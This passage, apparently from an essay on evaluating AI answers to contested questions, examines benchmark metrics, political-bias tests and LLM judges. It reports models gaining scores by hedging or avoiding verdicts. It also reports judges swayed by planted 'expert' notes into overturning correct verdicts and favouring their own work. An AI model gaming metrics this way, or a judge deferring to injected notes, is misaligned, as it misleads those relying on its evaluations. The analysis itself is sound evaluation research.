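Ranking the twelve models by answer length gives almost the same order as ranking them by Perspective Diversity. No model moves by more than one place, and the rank correlation is 0.97. Longer answers have room for more perspectives, so the correlation isn't necessarily a flaw. But GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowed when the researchers held answer length constant.

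The models also did much better when prompted for what the benchmark rewards. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the question was debatable and asking for various perspectives improved its Perspective Diversity from 4.63 to 3.14, and more detailed instructions improved it to 2.35. The detailed instructions also asked for the model's own informed opinion, but neither metric gives credit for one.

Xu and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.825 with human preferences as evidence that Perspective Diversity is valid. But they told the raters to prefer answers that flag the controversy, cover many angles and support each viewpoint with evidence. The correlation shows that the metric captures much of what the raters were told to look for, but it can't show that those criteria are the right ones.

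The evidence for Dispute Awareness is weaker. The researchers scored it with two models, which agreed with human labels 80% and 74% of the time. The published figures imply that people labelled about 76% of the answers as acknowledging a dispute, so a grader that gave every answer that label would have agreed with them about as often.

### A new argument against a survey

Suppose the question is whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, and the first response argues for two as follows. A friend who can see inside the closed box would advise the player to take both, whatever she saw, because that always yields $1,000 more. The player knows this without asking her, and should follow the advice. This argument is decades old and one-boxers reject it, but suppose that it is sound and that nobody had made it before this response.

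The second response says that philosophers disagree, summarises the usual case for each side, and adds that the answer may depend on what rationality means. It contains nothing new and reaches no conclusion.

The perplexities below are invented, but they lie roughly within the range of the published model averages.

| Partial answer | New argument | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| One box, because one-boxers end up richer | 6.0 | 3.2 |
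| Two boxes, because the choice can't change the contents | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| It depends on what rationality means | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Perspective Diversity (average) | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Dispute Awareness | 0 | 1 |

The survey scores better on both metrics, even though the first response is correct and the survey doesn't answer the question. Even if the first response had made the second partial answer perfectly predictable, its average would still have been 4.3. Xu and colleagues sometimes combine the metrics with adjustable weights, but no choice of weights would put the first response ahead, because it scores worse on both.

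The first response could get its missing point for Dispute Awareness by opening with "Philosophers disagree about this", and could improve its coverage by summarising the other positions. But the part about the friend, which is the only new contribution in either response, would earn nothing by itself because it matches no partial answer. Xu and colleagues describe a real case in which a model, asked whether animals deserve legal protections, pointed out that granting them legal personality could make animal populations harder to manage. The point was legitimate, but it didn't improve the score because it wasn't in the partial answers. They found that 3% to 9% of the answers from the six models they checked contained important viewpoints missing from the partial answers, and they consider this acceptable. It may be acceptable in a test of how well chatbots summarise debates, but those answers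 are the ones that matter most in philosophical research.

### Tests at AI companies

In July 2025, the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias within five weeks of each other.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, grades each response from 0 to 1 for five faults:

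- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

Lower scores are better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Under the third fault, a political opinion counts against a response however well the model defends it, which makes part of the expected form explicit.

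OpenAI also wrote reference responses to illustrate its standards, and used them first to guide the rubric and then to check the grader. Even these did not score a perfect zero. Either the responses have faults by OpenAI's own standard or the grader finds faults that aren't there, and the published figures don't show which.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for a policy and another against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of responses on whether one is better or both are similarly helpful. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs for which the grader assigns "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. The benchmark also measures how often models acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often they refuse.

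| Percentage | Even-handed | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96 | 34 | near 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 46 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 35 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 31 | 9 |

Newer models score near the top of the scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that it scored 98.3% for even-handedness, which leaves about 23 pairs where it wasn't even-handed.

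The even-handedness measure is fairer to one-sided arguments than DebateQA is. A forceful essay for gun control can do well if the model writes an equally forceful essay against it. But the measure assumes that both sides deserve equally good answers. Some prompts are requests for research that supports a position, and if the research strongly favours one side, an honest model should give that side a better answer. A grader who recognises this difference would mark the pair as uneven. A few of the 23 remaining pairs could be like this.

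The measure of opposing perspectives is harder to defend. In *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Anthropic's accompanying technical description, the grader rates hedging from 1 (a clear and confident argument) to 5 (so much hedging that the position is hard to make out). Responses rated 4 or 5 count as acknowledging opposing perspectives, and the system card labels higher percentages of such responses as better. A model could therefore improve its score by making its arguments less clear. An essay that states one strong objection and answers it might get only a 2.

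*Clash of Languages* (2026) adapts the same rubric but calls this measure hedging, and compares how much a model hedges on each side of a topic. That seems a better use of the measure, because hedging only when arguing for one side suggests bias, while hedging on everything may just be a habit.

Anthropic also checked whether other graders agreed with Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 gave the same even-handedness verdict 92% of the time, compared with 85% between human graders in a similar test. But the reported kappa for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 was only 0.55. These figures imply that the two models would agree (0.92 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 82% of the time by chance, because most pairs were rated even-handed.

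Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response said only that the issue was complex and that people see it differently, without doing what the user had asked. Claude, grading with the same rubric, failed such pairs. GPT-5 apparently accepted these responses because they sounded balanced.

### The case for balance

Anthropic makes the best argument for balance, which is that a model fails to respect users' independence and doesn't help them form their own judgements if it argues more persuasively for one side. This matters more for a chatbot than for a newspaper columnist, because a chatbot talks to millions of people who didn't choose it for its politics.

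Another argument is that a source which people on both sides trust is valuable in itself. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn this into a definition of neutrality in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They compare each side's average approval of the responses and discard any response if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The most neutral response is the remaining one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Suppose three responses get approval of 0.80 and 0.40, 0.65 and 0.65, and 0.50 and 0.50. The second is the most neutral. The third is equally balanced but is discarded because both sides prefer the second, so an evasive answer doesn't count as neutral if both sides like another answer more.

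In one test, 7,434 Americans rated responses to questions on 20 divisive issues. Some responses gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. These came out as the most neutral more often than any other kind, and on average the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5%. People's approval of them was less than 10% lower than their approval of responses that argued entirely for their own side.

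This is good evidence that balanced answers can keep both sides' trust, but much weaker evidence that the answers reason well. Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments showed that people rate political arguments more by whether they agree with them than by quality. Stray and colleagues found that people's ratings of approval, fairness and bias moved together, and they interpret the result as a measure of ideologically motivated approval. A sound argument that one side dislikes would therefore get low ratings from that side.

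A balanced answer can also be honest. Philosophers are split fairly evenly on Newcomb's problem, so a response that presents two-boxing as the settled answer misleads the reader about the state of the debate, even if two-boxing is right.

### The case against it

Giving every view equal coverage is misleading when the evidence for them is uneven. Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of how crop circles form, and one of the sample perspectives is that extraterrestrials made them. Perspective Diversity gives every partial answer equal weight, so a response that explained that people make crop circles but didn't mention extraterrestrials would lose marks. Xu and colleagues warn that users might take a wide range of views on climate change as a sign that all of them are equally valid. They also considered requiring a similar tone towards every perspective but dropped the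 idea, partly because one side often has far more support.

Stray and colleagues avoid much of this problem by including only disputes about values. For example, they ask whether people favour carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. That boundary is useful but won't always be clear, since a person's view of carbon taxes depends partly on how much they think the taxes would reduce emissions.

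Rewarding balance also makes it easy to earn marks by saying very little. The grading rubric in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. One is to write short, generic prose like an encyclopedia's. The other, "verdict avoidance", is to list facts about both sides and conclude that the matter "remains a significant debate". To keep such answers from scoring well, the rubric adds a helpfulness score and calls for a meaningful assessment of the perspectives. This is an improvement, but a grader must then judge how good the assessment is, which brings back the risk of favouring a conclusion.

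For philosophy, the most serious objection is that rewarding balance doesn't reward progress. Someone who finds a decisive flaw in the case for one-boxing should write a less balanced answer. But a benchmark that takes its perspectives from existing documents would score that answer lower than one that omitted the discovery and covered the old positions more fully. A model trained to score well on the benchmark would learn to write surveys of existing positions.

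### Choosing a standard for the task

No single standard of balance suits every request. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI answers about the news, sorts prompts into types such as factual, loaded and open-ended, and applies a different standard of neutrality to each. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) takes the same approach, but its verdict is only "approximate neutrality" because its experts' rules can't remove all the ambiguity.

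Balance is a good default when someone asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. The dispute is largely about values, and the person asking may not want a company's model to influence their vote. DebateQA's criteria also suit an introductory course, where an essay may be meant to show that the student knows the main positions. If a user asks for the best case for one side, the paired test is more appropriate, as long as the grader allows for real differences in the evidence.

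None of these standards suits a philosophical essay or a model meant to help with research. A reader can check an argument about Newcomb's problem step by step, so a forceful argument is unlikely to stop them from judging for themselves. A grader can still reasonably expect the writer to say that the question is disputed and to answer the strongest objection. That takes a few sentences, and the grader can check for it without requiring equal space for each side or penalizing a firm conclusion.

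## Answer keys and planted expectations

A judge that rewards its own expected answer might do better if given the correct answer first, and this works well when a correct answer exists. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The $21,000 total is spread evenly over the two years, so the expense for the first nine months is $7,875. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect.

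Five of the models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the experts and three of the judges, all of which are now outdated models.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference answer | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
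|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. On the others, Phi 4 did no better than chance. The judges seem to have rewarded agreement with their own answers, even on questions where the truth is known. A judge without a reference answer has to work out the solution itself. If it gets $10,500 for the nine months, a response of $7,875 looks wrong. Having the judges write out their own answers first didn't help on the questions they couldn't answer, and may have made GPT-4o worse. Giving them the expert's answer restored most of the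 agreement.

However, knowing the answer isn't always enough to grade well. When GPT-4o graded single responses without a reference answer, its kappa was only 0.46 even on questions it had answered correctly.

The reference answer also has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues introduced mistakes into the experts' answers that changed the final result but kept the style. They tested the edited answers on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and averaged the results over all five judges.

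| Reference answer | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.61 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer with a mistake added | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference answer was much worse than none because it led judges to reject correct responses, whereas an irrelevant one did not have this effect. Wrong reference answers also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 original MT-Bench reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or used invalid reasoning.

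Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, report similar problems in three languages. Without a reference answer, their judges tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgement in the sample that people checked. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on some questions with reference answers before trusting it without them. That is sensible for factual questions, but questions such as whether free will exists have no agreed answer to use as a reference.

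Developers also cannot simply correct for generosity, because some judges reject correct answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on statistics about solar cells. Without reference answers, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the incorrect answers, while Claude Opus rejected about 31% of the correct ones.

### When the judge disagrees with the key

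A judge's own answer to a question can conflict with the reference answer it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with false ones and told 13 judges to grade responses by the reference they were given. A response that matched the false reference therefore counted as correct.

On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the researchers replaced the reference answer with a random one of the same type, such as a different person's name. It fell from 99.1% to 77.1% when they used a plausible wrong answer. The drop nearly disappeared when the false reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the procedure but apparently overrode references that conflicted with their own answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage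 points on every set of questions.

Judges defer more to the material they are given when they have no knowledge of their own to check it against. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check the details an AI agent enters when it uses a tool, such as the ID number of a rental car, which no judge could know from its training. The researchers took 59 wrong values and added passages from the agent's history that happened to contain them. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of them, but the largest accepted only 2.

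Whether a judge should overrule its reference answer depends on which of them is right. Lee and colleagues count overruling as a failure because they told the judges to use the reference. Krumdick and colleagues describe cases in which a judge identified the reference as wrong and correctly accepted a response that contradicted it. On a contested question, nobody can say whether overruling the reference was a mistake or a correction. If the reference answer argues for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the judge leans towards taking one, it will reward two-boxing when it follows the reference and may reward one-boxing when it doesn't. A judge that follows the reference as closely as GPT-5 does would make the marking more predictable, but whoever wrote the reference answer would in effect have decided the question.

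### Many acceptable answers

A reference answer can make a judge less accurate even when nothing in it is false. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a judge look for factual errors in summaries of news articles. Showing the judge the original article greatly increased its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. With the reference summary but no article, the judge did no better than when it saw only the summary it was checking. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

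Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a judge that treats every departure from the reference as an error will penalize good work. Incomplete reference answers to factual questions cause the same problem. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading by reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 responses and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left something out. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a model judge's verdicts on legal answers. The judge was too strict in 10.8% of cases and too lenient in 0.9%, sometimes because it rejected an answer that was consistent with the law but less specific than it required.

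A response that matches a good reference answer is probably right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that a response is wrong. For factual questions, giving judges retrieved facts helps. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* describes 26 responses that counted as incorrect under the references but that human annotators considered correct. Judges with only the references gave these responses average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

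No retrievable facts settle whether a player in Newcomb's problem should take one box or two. A reference answer to that question is one philosopher's essay, so a judge that compares other essays with it is directly measuring how closely they conform to it. An essay can lose marks for defending the other side, for defending the same side with a different argument, or for raising an objection that the reference's author hadn't thought of. Using several reference answers, as DebateQA does, protects only the positions that those answers include.

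Reference answers remain useful for the parts of an essay that anyone can check. A judge could use one to see whether a student has described the dominance argument correctly, or has calculated the point at which one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. For the contested parts, researchers could at least measure how much the reference answer changes the score. They could have a one-boxer and a two-boxer each write a reference answer, and have the same judge score the same essays twice, once with each. If an essay scores higher when the reference agrees with its conclusion, quality can't explain the difference, because the essay hasn't changed.

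### Matching a list of premises

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) apply an answer key to philosophy. They extracted arguments, each a list of premises with a conclusion, from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A model is given either the premises or the conclusion and has to supply the other.

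One of their examples concerns an imaginary machine that guarantees a life of pleasure but cuts its user off from reality. If only pleasure and pain mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational. Refusing isn't irrational, because real friendships, knowledge and achievements are valuable in themselves. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides which of the model's claims match the key. Precision P is the share of the model's claims that match, recall R is the share of the key's claims that the model found, and the score combines them:

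F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the key has one conclusion, and a model lists that conclusion and three others. Its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.4, even if the three extra conclusions also follow from the premises.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on moral arguments. Kierans and colleagues then changed the instructions and found that much of the models' difficulty was with the format rather than the arguments themselves.

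| Change to the task | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many premises the key has | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.510 | 0.662 |
| Say how many premises the key has | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.488 | 0.665 |
| Explain what counts as an argument | GPT-5.1 | 0.586 | 0.660 |
| Explain what counts as an argument | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.463 | 0.558 |

Knowing the number of premises makes a model's answer look more like the key, but it doesn't make the model better at ethics. Models also lost marks for dividing a claim in two. If the key said that deception and breaking promises are wrong, a model that listed these as separate claims could score zero. When the researchers asked for only the most likely conclusion, GPT-5.1's score rose to 0.667, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 0.200.

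Another experiment gave the models only the premises, without the encyclopedia passage. Most models' scores barely fell, and some rose, including that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained at least 0.13. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models had already learned these arguments. The test may therefore reward familiarity with a standard argument as much as the ability to work one out.

The judge is another source of error. It agreed only moderately with a human rater (kappa of about 0.52) on a fairly narrow question, whether two sentences make the same claim. Even that figure may be slightly high, because the researchers tried several judges and kept the one that best matched the human grades. A single model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote every argument in the key. Human review removed about a third of them as unfaithful, invalid or trivial, but didn't add alternatives.

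Matching a key is easier to defend here than for an essay, because the task is to say what an existing argument claims, not whether it succeeds. But philosophers can reconstruct the same argument in different ways. Someone might argue against the machine on the grounds that most people would refuse it, treating their refusal as evidence about what is valuable. This is a recognisable version of the argument, but it would earn only partial credit because its premises differ from those in the key. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that overlap with a list can't measure whether an inference is valid, and say they need better ways to assess argument quality.

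### A false note from an expert

A reference answer gives the judge an explicit expectation. Judges can also pick up an expectation from a passing remark, such as a note that a previous reviewer found the work lacking. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested whether judges resist such notes when they can check the work themselves. The judges assessed AI agents that had attempted computer tasks such as moving database records or fixing software bugs. The judges could run code, query the database and open the files, and the researchers had independent tests of whether each agent had succeeded.

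Each judge first assessed a task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the agent's work and reached the opposite verdict "with confidence", and the judge assessed the task three more times. The main measure was the share of correct verdicts that the note turned into incorrect ones.

In the earlier example of the 200 database records, without the note, the judge passed the agent with 0.99 confidence. With the note, it ran much the same checks but failed the agent with 0.70 confidence, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Because the verdicts were opposite, the judge's assessment changed by more than the difference between 0.99 and 0.70.

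The researchers repeated this with four judges on five sets of tasks, about 980 tasks in all. The note overturned 31% of correct verdicts, averaged over every combination of judge and task set. The table pools the task sets for each judge.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if notes oppose only correct verdicts | Accuracy if notes oppose every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
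| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate when notes opposed its correct verdicts. In the last column, the notes also opposed incorrect verdicts, so some notes helped. Sonnet 4.6 lost 78 correct verdicts and gained 81, which left its accuracy about the same. But only about a third of the corrections across the four judges came from better investigation. In many of the other corrections, the judge had deferred to a note that happened to be right.

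In a further test, Sonnet 4.6 went through a list of possible faults and marked those it found in an agent's work, while a note claimed that certain faults were present. The judge marked 80% of the faults it had previously left unmarked when the note came from a domain expert, and 38% when it came from another model judge. A note containing "definitely" had almost three times the effect of one containing "might". Notes that only asked the judge to check for faults had much less effect than notes that asserted faults were present.

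Even a hint from a reviewer who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned about 11% of correct verdicts. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, but a weak hint can evidently do some harm.

The two Claude judges were more likely to change correct verdicts on tasks where they took more steps to investigate. The extra steps may not have caused the changes, since judges probably take more steps on harder tasks. Three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, classified how each correct verdict had become wrong. In 75% of Opus 4.7's cases and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's, the judge had found the right evidence and reached the right conclusion before reversing itself.

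In one of these cases, an agent had to find East Asian string instruments in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and it called one of them a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. Without a note, the judge called this a minor inaccuracy and passed the agent. With a note saying that the work was incomplete, the judge found the same discrepancy, called the name "factually incorrect" and failed the agent. Overall, the judge failed the agent in one of three runs without the note and in all three with it. The two judgments agreed about the instrument and differed only over how much the error mattered, which is also most of what a grader decides about a philosophical argument in an essay.

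In one test, telling Sonnet 4.6 not to trust earlier verdicts reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. That is more encouraging than the human experiments, where telling people to be unbiased didn't help. But the researchers wrote the warning knowing exactly what kind of note to expect, and it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Such a warning targets a statement in the judge's instructions, and may do much less about a leaning towards one-boxing that the judge acquired in training.

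### Explanations that follow the verdict

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied how judges' explanations change along with their verdicts. They had the same language model write two paraphrases of one summary, so neither had better content, and asked five small judges to compare them. They then added labels attributing one paraphrase to a language model and the other to an older, simpler program. Sometimes they swapped the labels or used a meaningless official-looking badge.

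In one test, the judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then learned which labels were supposedly correct. Under an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. The texts were equivalent and hadn't changed, so the judges had no good reason to switch.

The other results are less clear. The main measure of bias is the share of verdict changes that went towards the side the label favoured. The share was 100% with the original labels, but a judge would also score 100% if a label changed one verdict in a thousand and no others changed. With the labels swapped, the share was close to zero, which is odd if the judges were simply following labels.

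Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula is distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so a distance of 0.75 means a similarity of −0.5. A similarity that low would be surprising for two comments on the same pair of summaries, so the published figure may measure something else, such as the share of explanations that changed noticeably. The direction of the results is plausible, but they come from small models and have no margins of error.

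The researchers also tried making the judge collect evidence before stating a preference. The judge writes notes on each text, with quotations, and can't edit them later. It then scores the texts from the notes alone and finally picks a winner. Under this procedure, the judges changed their verdicts only 5% to 22% of the time when they learned the other labels. Part of the improvement probably comes from ties. Without labels, judges using the procedure declared 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. A tie was the right answer here, but a judge that calls most pairs equal would be little use for ranking essays that differ in quality.

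The procedure may also be less effective against bias about an essay's conclusion. A judge biased against the conclusion could collect quotations selectively, and locking the notes would then preserve that bias.

### Favouring its own work

Krumdick and colleagues also tested for self-preference by comparing how judges graded their own responses and those of other models. On average, judges accepted more incorrect responses when they had written the responses themselves. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or used its own, and smaller when it had one written by an expert.

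This comparison exaggerates self-preference because it doesn't keep the questions the same. When a judge grades its own incorrect response, the question is always one it got wrong, and judges are much worse at grading responses to such questions. Another model's incorrect response may be to a question the judge got right. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of incorrect responses to questions it got wrong and 20% of incorrect responses to questions it got right, whoever wrote them. It will accept 60% of its own incorrect responses. If other models' incorrect responses are split evenly between the two kinds of question, it will accept only 40% of those, a gap of 20 points without any favouritism.

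Other apparent self-preference may reflect real quality. Tapwal and colleagues found that their judges often preferred summaries by language models to those by older programs, but the language models' summaries often covered the material better and read more fluently. An earlier study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers. But in *Grounded but Not Immune*, the false notes had less effect on Sonnet 4.6 than on Opus 4.7 when the agent's work was by Sonnet 4.6, which would fit a preference for its own work. Sonnet 4.6 was also harder to sway on the other three sets of tasks, however, so it may be less deferential in general.

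On factual questions, a good part of the gap probably comes from shared mistakes and real differences in quality. None of these studies gives a figure for what remains after accounting for both. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' statistical model can estimate the remainder by comparing responses that people rated equally, but only if the human ratings are fair.

Self-preference is harder to estimate on contested questions because conformity would raise the same scores. A model's own essay on Newcomb's problem will tend to contain the conclusion, objections and style that the model expects when it judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that some research links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, and not only to which model wrote it. If that is right, a judge could give the same advantage to another writer's essay that makes the usual points in the usual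 way, and hiding the author's identity would not remove it.

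## Rubrics, panels and consistency tests compared

A remedy for unfair grading can make graders' marks more alike, or it can stop graders from rewarding the answer they expect. Graders who all expect the same answer already tend to agree, so making their marks more alike doesn't remove that expectation. A comparison of remedies should therefore check whether each one removes shared expectations or only reduces differences between graders.

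### How much a rubric helps

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of having a language model score open-ended answers by a rubric. The simplest puts the whole rubric in a single prompt. In the second, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. In the third, a model splits it into weighted subcriteria. In the fourth, the judge checks required items one at a time, and in the fifth, software searches for wording that works better on practice examples. The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row is for weaker judges.

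| | Pupils' argumentative essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Weighted subcriteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| One item at a time | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Automatic search for wording | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |
| Single rubric, weaker judge | 0.286 | 0.346 | – | 0.129 |

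RAND's headline result is that a single rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Those figures compare the first and last rows for the DNA orders and the harmful requests. But the weaker judges also used a single rubric, so the improvement comes from the better model. Because every judge used a rubric, the study can't show how much a rubric helps. It does show that the elaborate versions are seldom worth the extra effort. On the essays, the closest of the four to philosophical writing, three of the methods were almost tied.

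The experts' scores also served as the truth, so, as with LMCA, a judge that shared the experts' expectations would score better for it.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared judging with and without a rubric. Five model judges, all now out of date, picked the better chatbot answer in each of 400 pairs that people had already compared. Adding a rubric with five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning) changed the judges' agreement with people by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On 200 harder pairs, in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, the rubric lowered Llama 3.3 70B's agreement from 66.5% to 58.5% and made little difference to the other four. Criteria this general may add little to those a model already applies without a rubric.

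A rubric can at least make a judge more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), judges wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair of answers to that question. They then changed their verdicts 16% less often when the two answers swapped places. The researchers think that judges without a fixed rubric change their criteria from one pair to the next. However, a judge that writes its own rubric will include its own expectations, and will then apply them more consistently.

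### Criteria about content and criteria about reasoning

A rubric's criteria determine how much of an expected answer it contains. Suppose an exam question is "If every event is the inevitable result of earlier events, can anyone act freely?" Here are two ways to award ten marks.

| Criteria about content | Marks | Criteria about reasoning | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines determinism | 2 | States a conclusion clear enough to argue against | 2 |
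| Explains the consequence argument | 3 | Draws only inferences that follow from its premises | 3 |
| Explains the reply that a free act is one done willingly and without coercion | 3 | Defends the premise an informed opponent would be most likely to reject | 3 |
| Weighs both sides | 2 | Describes other people's views accurately | 2 |

According to the consequence argument, if determinism is true, nobody controls their own acts, because those acts follow from the laws of nature and the distant past, which nobody controls.

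Suppose a student ignores this argument and starts from excuses. We excuse a bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint, and we excuse a sleepwalker. We don't excuse them because their acts had earlier causes, since every act we blame people for may have had earlier causes too. The student concludes that learning that determinism is true would give us no new reason to excuse anyone, and defends this against the objection that our ordinary excuses might be too narrow. This essay might get 3 out of 10 under the content criteria, with 2 marks for defining determinism and 1 for touching on coercion. It could get 9 under the reasoning criteria. A competent summary of the textbook positions would get 10 for content and perhaps 5 for reasoning.

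The content criteria would probably produce better agreement, because any two graders can check whether an essay explains the consequence argument, but they may well disagree about whether it defends the argument's weakest premise. A department that chose its rubric by inter-rater agreement would therefore tend to choose the one that contains the expected answer. Quinn's rubric for the second-grader's story was also easy to apply, but its criteria matched what the teachers wanted to measure.

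Criteria about reasoning reduce the problem but don't remove it. A grader thinking of the consequence argument may decide that any informed opponent would raise it, and take off the same three marks. The LMCA raters had a detailed rubric about reasoning and still split over the critique about freedom. One safeguard would be to make graders identify the sentence where an argument fails before they take off marks for it. A grader might still expect a particular objection, but a second reader could see the complaint and judge whether it was fair.

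Criteria about content still suit an exam that tests whether students learned what a course taught.

### What averaging removes

Using several graders is the obvious way to stop one person's opinion from deciding a mark. Suppose each grader's mark is the essay's true quality, plus an error b that all the graders share, plus an individual error that is independent of everyone else's and has a standard deviation of s. The typical error of the average of n graders (the root mean square) is

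error = √(b² + s²/n)

Take an essay that every grader marks down by 0.10 for omitting an expected objection, and let s be 0.15.

| Graders | Individual part, s/√n | Shared part, b | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.10 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.087 | 0.10 | 0.132 |
| 9 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.101 |

Averaging nine graders' scores cuts the individual part of the error by two thirds, but adding graders does not reduce the shared part. The average from a hundred graders would have a tiny margin of error and still be wrong by 0.10.

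With model judges, a large part of the error is shared. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

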